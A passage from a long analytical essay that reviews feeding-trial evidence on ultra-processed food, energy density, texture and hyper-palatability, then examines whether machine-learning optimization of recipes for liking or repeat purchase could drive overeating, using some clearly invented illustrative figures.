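In a feeding trial, researchers change the food itself, whereas in the Merseyside trial they changed which advertisements children watched before measuring what they ate. Volunteers get all their meals from the research kitchen and eat as much as they like. Staff weigh the leftovers to work out how much each person ate, which is called ad libitum intake. Most of these trials are crossovers, in which every volunteer eats both diets in turn, so researchers can compare each person's intake on one diet with the same person's intake on the other.

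### Four weeks in an NIH hospital

Most of the debate goes back to one trial, *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019), in which 20 adults lived in a US National Institutes of Health hospital for four weeks. Everyone spent two weeks on a diet with 81 percent of its calories from ultra-processed food and two weeks on a diet with none, in random order. The meals provided about twice the calories each person needed, and the two diets offered nearly the same amounts of calories, fat, sugar, sodium and fibre.

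People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed diet, with a standard error of 106. They gained 0.9 kg on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed one. Scans showed that fat made up 0.7 kg of this 1.8 kg difference. That is close to what the extra calories would predict, since 508 a day for two weeks comes to about 7,100, enough for roughly 0.8 kg of body fat. Much of the rest was probably water, because people also ate more salt on the ultra-processed diet.

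Participants' average pleasantness ratings for the two diets differed by only 4.8 points on a 100-point scale, which could be due to chance, and their ratings of hunger and fullness did not differ significantly. With 20 participants, the trial can't rule out a true difference in pleasantness of about ten points. Still, a company that compared the diets by these pleasantness ratings would have had little warning that people would eat 500 more calories on the ultra-processed one.

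The diets were less well matched than the list of nutrients suggests. The ultra-processed meals were low in fibre, so the researchers dissolved fibre supplements in the drinks. The drinks also lowered the meals' average calories per gram to match the unprocessed meals, but drinks do little to fill people up. Excluding drinks, the ultra-processed meals had 1.96 calories per gram and the unprocessed meals had 1.06.

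The size of the effect may also have depended on the menu. One day a week, each person stayed in a sealed room that measured how many calories they burned, and ate meals served only on those days. On these days people ate nearly the same amount on both diets, 2,651 calories on the ultra-processed one and 2,627 on the unprocessed one. Confinement may have changed how they ate, or these two menus may not have differed in whatever caused the overeating on other days.

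Low protein is one possible cause of the overeating. The extra calories came from carbohydrate and fat, while protein intake stayed almost constant, as it would if people kept eating until they had enough protein. The ultra-processed diet was slightly lower in protein (14 percent of calories against 15.6), so people would have had to eat more of it to get the same amount. Hall and colleagues calculate that this could explain at most about half of the difference in calorie intake. It probably explains much less. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* (O'Neill, 2026) describes a 54-hour German trial of two ultra-processed diets, one with 13 percent protein and one with 30 percent. If people ate strictly to a protein target, the higher-protein diet should have more than halved their calorie intake, but it lowered intake by only 196 calories a day, and they still ate more than they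 burned.

### Trials in Japan, England and Virginia

Hamano and colleagues (2024) ran a smaller trial in a Japanese hospital, where nine men with overweight or obesity spent a week on each diet. Louie (2026), in *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, reports that the men ate 813.5 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 1.1 kg more. They also chewed less for each calorie. But they got about 35 grams of fibre a day on that diet, compared with 50 on the other, and Louie suggests that the difference in fibre could explain the result without any effect of processing. A trial this small and short can support the direction of the NIH result, but it can't show how large the effect is.

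UPDATE, the longest trial that provided all the food, took place in people's homes. In *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025) delivered meals to 55 adults in England with overweight or obesity, who ate each diet for eight weeks. Both diets followed the British government's advice on healthy eating. According to *Less processed diet may be more beneficial for weight loss*, the minimally processed diet included overnight oats and homemade spaghetti Bolognese, while the ultra-processed diet included breakfast oat bars and a lasagne ready meal.

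People lost weight on both diets, 2.06 percent of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05 percent on the ultra-processed diet. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.14 to 1.87 percentage points. For someone who weighs 90 kg, the average difference is about 0.9 kg in eight weeks, which would take a gap in intake of roughly 125 calories a day, a quarter of the NIH figure. The two trials are hard to compare because weight is only a rough guide to intake, but one would expect a smaller effect when both diets meet nutritional guidelines.

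Even the smaller effect is open to doubt. Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026) point out in *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* that ten people withdrew while on the minimally processed diet and none while on the ultra-processed one. The difference in weight loss also appeared only in the first eight weeks, before people switched diets. Participants found the minimally processed food less appealing, so some may have lost more weight because they liked their meals less.

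Rego and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood*, tested whether eating ultra-processed food changes appetite afterwards. At Virginia Tech, 27 people aged 18 to 25 spent two weeks on a diet with 81 percent of its calories from ultra-processed food and two weeks on one with none. The researchers fixed the number of calories and matched the diets for fibre, added sugar and energy density. After each diet, participants served themselves from a buffet that included both ultra-processed and other foods, and they ate about the same amount each time.

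The 18- to 21-year-olds did eat more after the ultra-processed diet. This comparison was exploratory and used only part of an already small sample, so the result justifies another trial but is too weak to rely on.

Blood tests are consistent with the overall result. Van Bruinessen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Satiety responsiveness following dietary exposure to ultra-processed foods*, gave 32 people an identical 552-calorie meal before and after two weeks of almost entirely ultra-processed food. Hunger and fullness hormones responded to the meal as they had before the diet, although people reported slightly more hunger. Neither study lasted long enough to rule out a slow change, but together they suggest that the overeating in the NIH trial came from the food itself and not from damage to people's appetite.

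### Matched meals and insulin

A 2026 study in *Nature Metabolism*, described in Dolan's *Even when calories and nutrients match, ultraprocessed foods trigger a larger insulin surge* (2026), compared meals instead of whole diets. Zach Hutelin, Alexandra DiFeliceantonio and colleagues at Virginia Tech served 57 healthy-weight adults an ultra-processed meal and a less processed one, matched on a dozen nutritional measures. Blood insulin rose substantially higher after the ultra-processed meal, and the body was slower to switch to burning carbohydrate. These differences correlated with activity in reward areas of the brain when participants looked at photographs of food.

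Feeding trials are the best evidence so far that processing has effects a nutrition label doesn't show. A plausible reason is that industrial processing breaks up the structure of the ingredients, so the gut absorbs them faster. *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?* (2026) calls for a new account of diet and obesity based on such metabolic effects.

The larger insulin response doesn't show that ultra-processed food causes overeating, because the reported results cover how people responded to set meals, not how much they ate when they could choose. People liked the two kinds of food equally and bid similar amounts of money for them. They also burned slightly more calories after the ultra-processed meal, which would work against weight gain. Linking the insulin result to overeating would require evidence that people with the larger response go on to eat more.

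### How fast the calories go in

Two measurable properties of food do have a known connection to intake. Energy density is the number of calories in a gram of food. Eating rate is the number of grams a person eats per minute, which depends heavily on texture because hard, dry or chewy food takes longer to make safe to swallow. Multiplying them gives the energy intake rate:

energy intake rate (calories per minute) = energy density (calories per gram) × eating rate (grams per minute)

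The table compares a soft, dense food with a chewy, dilute one, using invented figures.

| | Macaroni cheese | Grain and vegetable salad |
|---|---|---|
| Energy density | 2 calories per gram | 1 calorie per gram |
| Eating rate | 50 grams per minute | 25 grams per minute |
| **Energy intake rate** | **100 calories per minute** | **25 calories per minute** |
| Calories eaten if the person stops after 8 minutes | 800 | 200 |
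| Calories eaten if the person stops after 400 grams | 800 | 400 |

The last two rows show that calorie intake depends on what makes people stop eating. If people stopped after a set time, they would eat four times as many calories from the macaroni. If they stopped after a set weight, eating speed would make no difference and only energy density would matter. Real eaters are somewhere in between, and they also respond to the calories themselves.

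In the 2019 NIH trial, people ate 37 grams and 48 calories a minute at ultra-processed meals, compared with 30 grams and 31 calories at unprocessed ones (Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues, 2025, *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*). They ate the ultra-processed meals about 23 percent faster by weight, and each gram contained about 26 percent more calories. These two differences contributed almost equally to the 55 percent increase in calories per minute. Daily calorie intake was only about 20 percent higher, so people must have made up for much of the difference by stopping sooner. People with larger differences in calories per minute between the diets also tended to have larger differences in total intake, but the correlation was moderate (0.45).

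### Same processing, different texture

Ultra-processed food is often soft, which makes it hard to tell whether the processing or the softness leads people to eat more. Teo and colleagues separated the two in a Singapore study of 50 adults, which O’Neill summarizes. Each person ate four lunches on different days:

| | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-processed | Instant mashed potato, battered fish bites, creamy coleslaw | Waffle fries, vegetable crisps, dried mango |
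| Minimally processed | Homemade mashed potato, steamed vegetables | Multigrain rice, fresh salad, baked chicken |

People ate 21 to 26 percent less of the hard lunches than of the soft ones, whether or not the food was ultra-processed. The largest gap, about 300 calories, was between the soft ultra-processed lunch and the hard minimally processed one.

A study of a single lunch can't show whether people make up the difference at dinner. Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025), in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, tested this over two weeks at Wageningen University in the Netherlands. Their 41 participants tried two diets, both about 95 percent ultra-processed. One was made of foods that need a lot of chewing, and the other of softer foods. The researchers told them the study was about protein, and only four guessed the real purpose.

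The two diets were processed to almost the same degree, but eating rates on them differed by 43 percent. People ate 369 fewer calories a day on the slow diet (95 percent confidence interval 221 to 517), and the gap did not shrink over the two weeks. Of the 41 participants, 37 ate less on the slow diet. Participants liked both diets equally, rating them about 70 on a 100-point scale, and felt about as full after meals on both.

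But the diets differed in fat as well as texture. Fat supplied 22 percent of the calories on the slow diet and 33 percent on the fast one, and people on the slow diet ate less than half as much saturated fat. Adjusting for fat reduced the estimate only to 310 calories, but a statistical adjustment can't fully separate the effects of fat and texture when the menu changed both together. Body weight did not differ between the diets, but body fat fell by 0.43 kg on the slow diet, about what a gap of 369 calories a day should produce in two weeks.

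A smaller trial at the same university had a weaker result. Van Bruinessen, Heuven and colleagues (2026), in *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake*, gave 20 people slow or fast breakfasts and dinners for 11 days, with the same fixed lunches on both diets. On the slow diet, people ate 32 percent more slowly and consumed 6 percent less food by weight, but their calorie intake was not significantly lower. The researchers matched the energy density of whole meals but not of each item, which let people pick the denser items from the slow meals, as they did on average. People also liked the slow breakfasts better and ate more of them.

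Forde and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from single-meal studies, that a 20 percent change in eating rate changes intake by about 10 percent. By that rule, intake in the two-week trial should have fallen by about a fifth, but it fell by 14 percent. The result of the 11-day trial fell further short of the rule, even allowing for the fixed lunches. Texture very probably affects how much people eat, but less over two weeks than at one meal, and a few dense items can cancel the effect.

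### The thresholds for hyper-palatable food

Another explanation for overeating is that manufacturers combine fat, sugar and salt in proportions that people find hard to stop eating. To make this testable, Tera Fazzino of the University of Kansas and colleagues proposed numerical thresholds. FoodNavigator's *Hyperpalatability* lists the three combinations, any one of which makes a solid food "hyper-palatable":

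- more than 25 percent of calories from fat, and at least 0.30 percent sodium by weight
- more than 20 percent of calories from fat, and more than 20 percent from sugar
- more than 40 percent of calories from carbohydrate, and at least 0.20 percent sodium by weight

The best-liked recipe for the invented biscuit in the first section, with 24 percent sugar and 20 percent butter, is hyper-palatable because about 33 percent of the calories in the dough come from fat and 21 percent from sugar. The version with 18 percent sugar and 17 percent butter gets about 17 percent of its calories from sugar. If the butter is unsalted, that version meets none of the three definitions of hyper-palatability, though its predicted liking is only 0.18 points lower on a nine-point scale.

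Foods from different Nova groups can exceed the thresholds. An omelette cooked at home with meat, oil and salt can exceed them. In a database of American foods, about 49 percent of products labelled as reduced in or free of fat, sugar, salt or calories also exceeded them.

Richard Mattes, Rutigliani and their colleagues reject the concept. They argue that palatability is not a property of a food, because a food's appeal depends on the eater's culture, age, genes and health. Ciarán Forde, who worked on the Wageningen trials, told FoodNavigator much the same and said that the term has "no scientific standing". FoodNavigator notes that Forde used to work for Nestlé and has received research funding from other large food companies.

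Fazzino replies that foods with these pairs of ingredients at these levels do not occur in nature. When the researchers applied the definition to the American database, no fresh fruit, meat or fish met it, but more than four-fifths of fried or sweet foods did. A definition can therefore sort foods by composition even if not everyone enjoys them. In an analysis of NIH trials that Brunstrom and colleagues cite, Fazzino, Hall and colleagues also found that people ate more calories at meals with more hyper-palatable food.

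Mattes and Forde are right about the word, since tasters disagree a great deal about what they like and the NIH volunteers did not rate the ultra-processed meals as significantly more pleasant. But the thresholds could still predict how much people eat, whatever they are called. Dolan describes a 2018 experiment in which people offered more money per calorie for snacks that combined fat and carbohydrate than for snacks with only one of them, even though they liked both kinds equally. This suggests they wanted the combined snacks more, a difference that a tasting panel would not have detected.

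### The NIH four-diet trial

The NIH designed a second trial to measure the effects of energy density and hyper-palatable food separately. Each participant spent a week on each of four diets. Kevin Hall, who led both NIH trials, presented interim results for 18 of the planned 36 participants in *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods*. The intake figures below are approximate.

| Diet | Calories per gram, without drinks | Calories from hyper-palatable food | Interim daily intake, compared with the minimally processed diet |
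|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 0.99 | 53% | – |
| Ultra-processed, low density | 1.01 | 55% | +170 calories |
| Ultra-processed, high density | 1.90 | 56% | +800 calories |
| Ultra-processed, high density, more hyper-palatable food | 1.95 | 74% | +1,000 calories |

Nearly doubling the energy density added about 630 calories a day, the only single step that was statistically significant. Raising the share of hyper-palatable food added about 200 (p = 0.07). The remaining 170 calories are the difference between an ultra-processed diet and a minimally processed one with the same energy density and nearly the same share of hyper-palatable food (p = 0.11). *Ultra-processed foods and calories* (Nestle, 2024) gives 630 as the difference between the second and fourth diets in the table, but the steps add up to 1,000 only if 630 is the difference between the second and third.

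The test of hyper-palatable food was mild because even the minimally processed diet got more than half its calories from such food. The comparison was between 56 and 74 percent of calories, and a comparison with a diet containing none might show a larger effect.

People again reported no significant difference in how pleasant the meals were. Their eating rate didn't differ significantly either, so in this trial energy density seems to have raised intake without faster eating.

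These figures come from half the planned sample and could change. The trial ended in August 2025 with 66 people enrolled, according to BiotechHunter's *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism*, which copies the trial's registry entry. The full results do not seem to have appeared yet.

### Large meals with few calories

Brunstrom and colleagues, including Hall, reanalyzed the 2019 data to see which items people had chosen from each meal. Not counting drinks and snacks, people ate 57 percent more food by weight on the unprocessed diet but took in 330 fewer calories a day. All 20 participants ate more by weight on that diet. About half of what they ate on it, mostly fruit and vegetables, had less than one calorie per gram. They left more calorie-dense foods, such as pasta, steak and cream, on the plate.

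This complicates the usual explanations. If slower eating simply led to smaller meals, the unprocessed meals should have weighed less. People also partly chose the low energy density of what they ate, since they could have filled up on the pasta.

Brunstrom and colleagues suggest that people were seeking vitamins and minerals. On the unprocessed diet, these came largely from fruit and vegetables, which take up room in the stomach and contain few calories. On the ultra-processed diet, they came from higher-calorie foods such as French toast sticks and fortified cereal, so people didn't have to choose between micronutrients and calories.

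The choices are well documented, but the reason for them is a guess. People ate 99 percent of the blueberries and only 25 percent of the side salad, which a liking for sweet fruit explains at least as well as a search for nutrients does. A simpler explanation may be that people ate their usual bulk of food, choosing from whatever was pleasant and available.

The team also fitted an equation that accounts for 88 percent of the calorie gap between the diets. Its two inputs are how evenly each meal's calories are split between fat and carbohydrate, and what share of them comes from items with less than one calorie per gram. The second input is nearly a measure of energy density, so the equation supports the importance of density more than it supports the vitamin theory.

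### The critics' case

Rutigliani and colleagues conclude that the trials do not adequately support a causal link between highly processed food and obesity. They have several good arguments and a few weaker ones.

They are right that the hospital trials were short and small. They also emphasize that daily intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 calories with each day of the 2019 trial, and calculate that the gap between the diets would have closed within two more weeks. This assumes that the decline would have continued at the same rate. It also leaves out a smaller decline on the unprocessed diet, which would extend the estimate to about three weeks. In the final week of each diet, the gap still averaged 459 calories a day. Even if it had closed after three more weeks, the total surplus would have been about 11,000 calories, or somewhat more than a kilogram of fat. No trial has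 run long enough to show whether the weight gain would stop there or continue.

The diets were also more extreme than what people normally eat. One provided 81 percent of its calories from ultra-processed food and the other none, while Americans get about 55 percent. If the effect is proportional, which nobody has tested, someone who went from 55 to 35 percent would eat about 125 fewer calories a day.

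Louie mainly objects that the foods differed in much more than processing. In the NIH trial, one diet included ravioli and the other baked cod. The differences are clearer in a Danish trial of 43 young men, where the ultra-processed diet had twice the saturated fat, 20 times the added sugar and a quarter of the fibre of the unprocessed diet for the same number of calories. The men lost weight only on the unprocessed diet, although their reported calorie intake did not differ significantly between the two. A trial like that can show that one menu is worse than another, but not that processing is the reason.

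Louie also reasonably objects to describing the UPDATE result as "excess consumption", since people lost weight on both diets. In the NIH trial, however, people gained weight and body fat on the ultra-processed diet, so "overeating" is accurate there.

Rutigliani and colleagues' historical argument is less convincing. Obesity in the United States rose from about 12 percent of people in 1980 to almost 35 percent in 2016, while the share of highly processed food in the diet stayed within a few percentage points of its 1988 level. But if biscuits and ready meals became denser, softer or larger over those decades, people could have eaten more calories with no change in the share that Nova would classify as ultra-processed.

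### How much of the effect is processing

The best-supported finding is that changing the menu can alter intake by several hundred calories a day without noticeably changing how much people like the food. This effect appeared in the 2019 NIH trial, the Wageningen two-week trial and the interim results of the four-diet trial. Critics have shown that its size is uncertain and its duration unknown, but not that it was due to chance.

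Energy density is the best-supported cause of overeating. Texture has the next-best support, though one of the two longer trials found no effect on calorie intake. The evidence that hyper-palatable combinations are a separate cause is suggestive at best.

Whether processing itself makes people overeat remains open. When the NIH researchers matched the diets for energy density and hyper-palatable food, about 170 of the 1,000 extra calories remained, and with only 18 people that difference could be chance. In the Singapore study, texture had a large effect on how much people ate, whether or not the lunch was ultra-processed. The insulin study is a reason not to dismiss processing altogether, but it concerns metabolism rather than appetite.

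The distinction between processing and calorie density matters less in a supermarket than in a laboratory, because the two often go together. Removing water from a food helps it keep for months but also packs more calories into each gram, which is one reason the Lunchables team ended up with crackers rather than carrots. People who cut down on ultra-processed food will therefore often eat a less calorie-dense diet, even if processing itself has no effect. But ultra-processed food doesn't have to be calorie-dense. The NIH kitchen made an ultra-processed diet with about one calorie per gram, and people ate roughly 630 fewer calories a day on it than on the denser ultra-processed diet, with no significant difference in how pleasant they found the meals.

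## Does optimizing for appeal cause overeating?

Feeding trials show that people eat far more of some foods than of others they like equally well. The trials don't show how the foods that people overeat came to fill the shops. One explanation is that companies optimized them for appeal, in which case better software would make the problem worse. The argument has four premises:

1. Food companies' systems optimize liking, repeat purchase or sales.
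2. Liking, repeat purchase and sales rise with the properties that make people eat more.
3. Stronger optimization therefore yields foods that people overeat.
4. Overeating harms health.

The first premise is true of companies but only partly true of their software. A manufacturer has to sell food to survive, and *The Purpose of Food Processing and Ultra-Processed Food* treats industrial ingredients and cosmetic additives as a marker of products optimized for profit. Recipe models have narrower targets. Mondelēz's tool accounts for cost and nutrition as well as taste, and no public document shows a recipe model trained on repeat purchases. The premise fits ranking and advertising systems better, because many of them learn directly from orders.

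### The comparison with cigarettes

In *From Tobacco to Ultraprocessed Food*, Gearhardt, Brownell and Brandt (2026) make the most forceful case that appeal and overeating are linked. They argue that cigarettes and many ultra-processed foods are engineered delivery systems. People rarely binge on corn on the cob, but processing changes how much of a rewarding substance a product delivers, how fast it does so, and what sensations come with it.

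Most cigarettes contain 1 to 2 percent nicotine by weight, because less would not satisfy smokers and more could make them feel sick. Refined carbohydrates and fats have the same role in food, though their doses vary more. The foods people most often describe as addictive, such as chocolate, ice cream, crisps and pizza, are typically 25 to 50 percent carbohydrate and 10 to 35 percent fat.

How quickly a substance is delivered affects how addictive it is. A nicotine patch often contains more nicotine than a cigarette but has little addictive potential, because it releases the drug slowly and without the taste or ritual of smoking. Food manufacturers speed up delivery by removing fibre and water, and sometimes by using enzymes to break down starch. Gearhardt and colleagues call the resulting foods "prechewed" and "predigested".

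The third element, hedonic engineering, means designing the sensations themselves. Menthol makes smoke less harsh, and emulsifiers make food feel creamy and then dissolve quickly. Companies can also design flavours to fade. Jim Hassel, of the flavour company Givaudan, said on the American television programme *60 Minutes* that a flavour shouldn't linger, "because you're not going to eat more of it if it lingers". His statement is more explicit about increasing intake than anything food companies have said about their AI systems.

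Gearhardt and colleagues describe their article as a conceptual analysis, so it draws parallels without testing them. Some of these parallels are weaker than they look. The article contrasts pretzels, which are about 70 percent carbohydrate, with potatoes, which are 17 to 20 percent, but a potato is about four-fifths water and would be over 80 percent carbohydrate if completely dried. Much of the difference in "dose" is therefore a difference in energy density, which the feeding trials do support as a cause of overeating. The dopamine figures, many of them from animals, are hard to compare because the article switches between "of baseline" and "above baseline". A level at 120 percent of baseline is a 20 percent increase, while a level 120 percent above baseline is more than double the baseline.

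David Ludwig, in *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?*, rejects the idea that modern food is excessively tasty, but he describes evidence that supports the argument about speed. It comes from a blinded experiment on two meals matched for calories, macronutrients and sweetness. Four hours after the meal with fast-digesting carbohydrate, participants had lower blood sugar, felt hungrier and showed more activity in a brain region involved in craving. If fast digestion makes people hungry again sooner, it could raise intake without making food taste any better. Ludwig does not report how much the participants ate next, however.

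### Food brands that tobacco companies owned

For part of this history, cigarette companies also owned food companies. R.J. Reynolds owned Nabisco, and Philip Morris bought General Foods and Kraft in the 1980s to share flavour additives, processing methods and design expertise between cigarettes and food, according to the American Public Health Association.

Fazzino, Jun and colleagues (2023), in *US tobacco companies selectively disseminated hyper-palatable foods into the US food system*, compared 105 foods from tobacco-owned brands with 587 others sold between 1988 and 2001. The tobacco-owned foods were 29 percent more likely to meet the hyper-palatable threshold for fat and sodium, and 80 percent more likely to meet the threshold for carbohydrate and sodium. By 2018, both kinds of hyper-palatable food were common whether or not a tobacco company had ever owned the brand. Gearhardt, in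 *U.S. House of Representatives Testimony*, says other companies had caught up.

These figures don't show that tobacco companies changed the recipes. A company that buys a maker of crackers or processed cheese acquires foods that are already salty. Philip Morris bought General Foods in 1985, three years before the data begin, so the study can't compare those brands before and after the sale. In the University of Kansas' *Study Shows Food from Tobacco-owned brands more 'hyperpalatable' than competitors' food*, Fazzino acknowledges that the data can't be used to determine intent. Distribution may have mattered as much as formulation. Fazzino's later study of more than 100 internal documents, reported in Health Policy Watch's *Big Tobacco Engineered Ultra Processed Food*, found that tobacco companies used their existing businesses and infrastructure to build global food companies.

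Internal documents are better evidence of what the companies wanted. *How Big Tobacco Helped Shape the Design of Ultra-Processed Foods* (Colliver, 2026) describes research by Laura Schmidt of the University of California, San Francisco, into Lunchables, which Philip Morris acquired while they were still in development. When the artificial fats in the low-fat version tasted bad, the food designers turned to the company's experts on nicotine and flavour, and used electrodes to record consumers' brain waves. Fazzino told Michigan Public (2026) that tobacco companies developed reduced-fat foods expressly to keep customers who might otherwise have stopped eating products such as cheese.

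Philip Morris applied cigarette research to food, and one of its stated aims was to keep customers. It is unclear whether the research worked, since low-fat Lunchables still failed.

### The dispute over food addiction

Neither of the two main medical diagnostic manuals lists addiction to ultra-processed food. The International Food and Beverage Alliance, an industry group, says there is no scientific consensus that these foods are addictive in the way tobacco is.

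Richard Mattes goes further in IFT's *UPFs and Hyper-Palatability Under the Microscope*, arguing that nobody can be truly addicted to something they need to live. This doesn't rule out addiction to particular foods such as crisps, which people can live without as long as they get energy and nutrients elsewhere.

McCarthy, Lov and Ferguson (2026) raise a better objection in *Food Industry Engineering Is Less Important Than Access to Gut Microbiota-Accessible Foods*. When volunteers in feeding trials switched from ultra-processed to minimally processed diets, they reported no withdrawal symptoms or signs of tolerance (needing ever larger doses).

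Gearhardt, Brownell and Brandt (2026) replied in August in *Beyond False Dichotomies in Ultra‐Processed Food Policy*. They note that the US Surgeon General's 1988 report called cigarettes addictive without requiring marked withdrawal or tolerance. Experts had earlier classed cocaine and nicotine as "habituating" rather than addictive because neither fitted a definition based on opioids. The 2019 NIH trial also recruited a general sample rather than people who eat compulsively, so it could easily have missed an addiction that affects a minority. Gearhardt discloses consulting for law firms on ultra-processed food.

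The reply is right about the definition and the sample, but addiction in a susceptible minority can't explain why almost everyone in the Wageningen study ate more on the soft diet. People can overeat without being addicted, and the four premises don't depend on addiction. Gearhardt and colleagues also hold that the harms are clear whether or not these foods are addictive.

### Do people eat more of what they like?

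The second premise is harder to defend, at least for liking. *Can the Palatability of Healthy, Satiety-Promoting Foods Increase with Repeated Exposure* notes that in controlled studies, people eat more of food they enjoy, other things being equal. But the size of the effect varies. In *The Immediate and Delayed Effects of TV*, the correlation between people's liking for three snacks and how much they ate was only 0.17, so liking accounted for 3 percent of the variation in intake. In *Chronic pain precedes disrupted eating behavior in low-back pain patients*, the correlation was 0.60 among healthy people eating a favourite pudding, so liking accounted for 36 percent.

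Both studies compare people who differ in how much they like a given food, whereas an optimizer compares recipes. The Wageningen trial, which compared two diets, is more relevant. Forde and colleagues found that people ate more at meals they liked better, but adjusting for liking reduced the gap between the diets only from 369 to 365 calories a day, so liking explained almost none of the difference.

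Research on what people like leads to a similar conclusion. University of Bristol's *New research finds that ultra-processed foods taste no better* describes a study by Peter Rogers and colleagues, in which people liked foods more if the calories were split fairly evenly between carbohydrate and fat, or if the taste was intense. They liked high-fibre foods less. An optimizer that followed these preferences would remove fibre and add salt or sugar, which supports the premise. But neither energy density, the best-supported cause of overeating, nor the degree of processing determined liking. The study also took place online, as Nestle (2024) emphasizes in *The pushback on ultra-processed*, so participants rated the foods without eating them.

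Finlayson, Allen and Baaij (2025), in *Food-level predictors of self-reported liking and hedonic overeating*, asked about liking and overeating separately. The research covered more than 3,000 British adults and 400 foods, and "hedonic overeating" means eating for pleasure rather than hunger, according to ConfectioneryNews' *UPFs are not the devil to clean-label’s angel* (2025). Green Queen's *Nutrition & Sensory Perceptions Promote Overeating Far More Than UPFs, Shows Study* reports that nutrient content explained about 20 percent of the variation in liking but 40 to 60 percent of the variation in overeating. Knowing that a food was ultra-processed added at most 7 percentage points to the variation explained. If these self-reports are accurate, a company could predict overeating from a nutrition label more easily than liking.

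Defenders of the industry can also point out that taste sells healthy food. Better flavour might have made the bean burger in the San Francisco study a success. *Ultraprocessed Foods and Obesity Risk* points out that liking does not keep rising with fat, sugar and salt. A search that optimizes only for liking stops where liking peaks, and Google's best-rated cookies had far less sugar than the traditional recipe. Gearhardt and colleagues reply that many "healthier" products keep the features that drive overeating and change only the image. That warning is fair for a protein bar but hardly applies to a tastier lentil soup.

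Optimizing for objectives other than appeal, such as a long shelf life, can also cause overeating, since drying a food concentrates its calories. A company could prevent some of this without giving up industrial food. Hall says in IFT's *Probing the Gray Areas of UPF Research* that the NIH four-diet trial is finished, and that lowering both energy density and the number of hyper-palatable foods prevented overeating on a diet that was still 80 percent ultra-processed.

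### Market share and total calories

Companies often say they compete for market share and don't try to make people eat more overall. Winning customers from competitors can be hard to distinguish in sales data from getting existing customers to eat more. Suppose two brands of crisps each have 100 customers who buy one bag a week. The first brand changes its recipe, and its customers now finish a bag in five days instead of seven. It now sells 140 bags a week, and its share rises from 50 to 58 percent. Nobody has switched brands, but people are buying 20 percent more crisps.

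Total consumption might not rise if those customers ate less of something else. But a program that maximizes market share would favour the new recipe either way, and the company could honestly describe the result as a competitive success. The experiments on advertisements and smart trolleys suggest that food marketing doesn't only move customers between brands.

### What machine learning adds

Companies designed food for appeal long before they had machine learning, so the new methods matter only if they add something. A finer search is the most obvious addition, and its effect on intake depends on how closely liking and intake are linked:

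extra intake = gain in liking × correlation between liking and intake × spread of intake

The gain is measured in standard deviations. Suppose intake of a snack has a standard deviation of 50 calories across recipes, and the correlation across recipes is 0.3. Both figures are hypothetical, because nobody has published the real ones.

| Search | Gain in liking | Extra calories per serving |
|---|---|---|
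| Taste 20 recipes and keep the best | 1.87 | 28 |
| Screen 1,000 recipes with a perfect model | 3.24 | 49 |
| Screen 1,000 recipes with a model whose predictions correlate 0.42 with liking | 1.36 | 20 |

Searching fifty times as many recipes less than doubles the effect. With a model about as accurate as the TasteBench average, the larger search has a smaller effect than properly tasting 20 recipes, although a company can combine the two by tasting the recipes the model ranks highest. The third premise depends entirely on the second, because if liking and intake were uncorrelated, no amount of searching for better-liked recipes would raise intake.

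A tool that makes development two to five times faster lets a company try more recipes a year, but it doesn't change which recipes the company prefers.

Personal targeting and feedback from sales are more worrying because they change what the system learns from. A tasting panel counts every person equally, but a model trained on sales gives more weight to people who buy more. Suppose 10 of a product's 100 customers buy nine packets a month and the other 90 buy one each. The 10 heavy buyers account for half of all sales, so their behaviour gets half the weight. If Gearhardt and colleagues are right that a minority eat some foods compulsively, such a model would give that minority more weight than a panel does. Ranking and advertising systems can then show the product to more people like them.

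### One-bite liking and repeat purchase

The choice of training signal could matter more than the power of the search. One-bite liking scores come from people who have had only a mouthful or two. Repeat purchase is in many ways a better measure of satisfaction, because it comes from people who took the food home and finished it. It would reflect a flavour that becomes tiresome by the third day, but it also reflects how quickly people finish the packet.

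Take two invented biscuits that differ mainly in texture, each with 70 calories and sold in packets of 12:

| | Chewy, filling biscuit | Soft, less filling biscuit |
|---|---|---|
| One-bite liking (1–9) | **7.2** | 7.0 |
| Biscuits eaten per day | 3 | 4 |
| Days a packet lasts | 4 | 3 |
| Packets bought in 12 weeks | 21 | **28** |
| Calories per day | 210 | 280 |

The system trained on liking picks the chewy biscuit, while the one trained on repeat purchase picks the soft biscuit, which people like slightly less. The second system has no data on fullness. It has learned only that people tend to buy recipes with less fibre or a softer texture again sooner, so it recommends more of them. The developers might take the repeat purchases as loyalty and never learn that the biscuit leaves people hungry.

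This is an inference from how such models learn, and no published experiment seems to have tested it. One reason to doubt it is that some customers might notice that the soft biscuit doesn't satisfy them and stop buying it. If more than a quarter did, the chewy one would sell better. The inference also depends on the model predicting how many packets a customer buys. A model that predicted only whether a customer buys again within 12 weeks would score the two biscuits equally.

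Other research makes the inference more plausible. *Fat and Carbohydrate Interact to Potentiate Food Reward in Healthy Weight* notes that people are worse at estimating how filling energy-dense food will be, so they may not realise that the biscuit is why they are still hungry. According to the University of Bristol, Rogers's group is testing whether people prefer foods that are less filling for their calories. If they do, even optimizing for a liking score would favour such foods to some extent, and the two systems would differ less than in the table.

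A system trained directly on intake would be the most effective at raising it. Hoch, Kreitz and colleagues (2015) found in *Fat/carbohydrate ratio but not energy density determines snack food intake* that a particular ratio of fat to carbohydrate led rats to eat even when they were already full. Rats are a poor guide to human snacking, and human trials point more towards energy density as the driver of intake. But the result suggests that intake can have its own peak, which an optimizer could find as Moskowitz found the bliss point for sugar.

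### The weakest premise and how to test it

The fourth premise has the best support. People in the 2019 NIH trial gained body fat within two weeks of overeating, and the link between long-term weight gain and diseases such as diabetes is well established.

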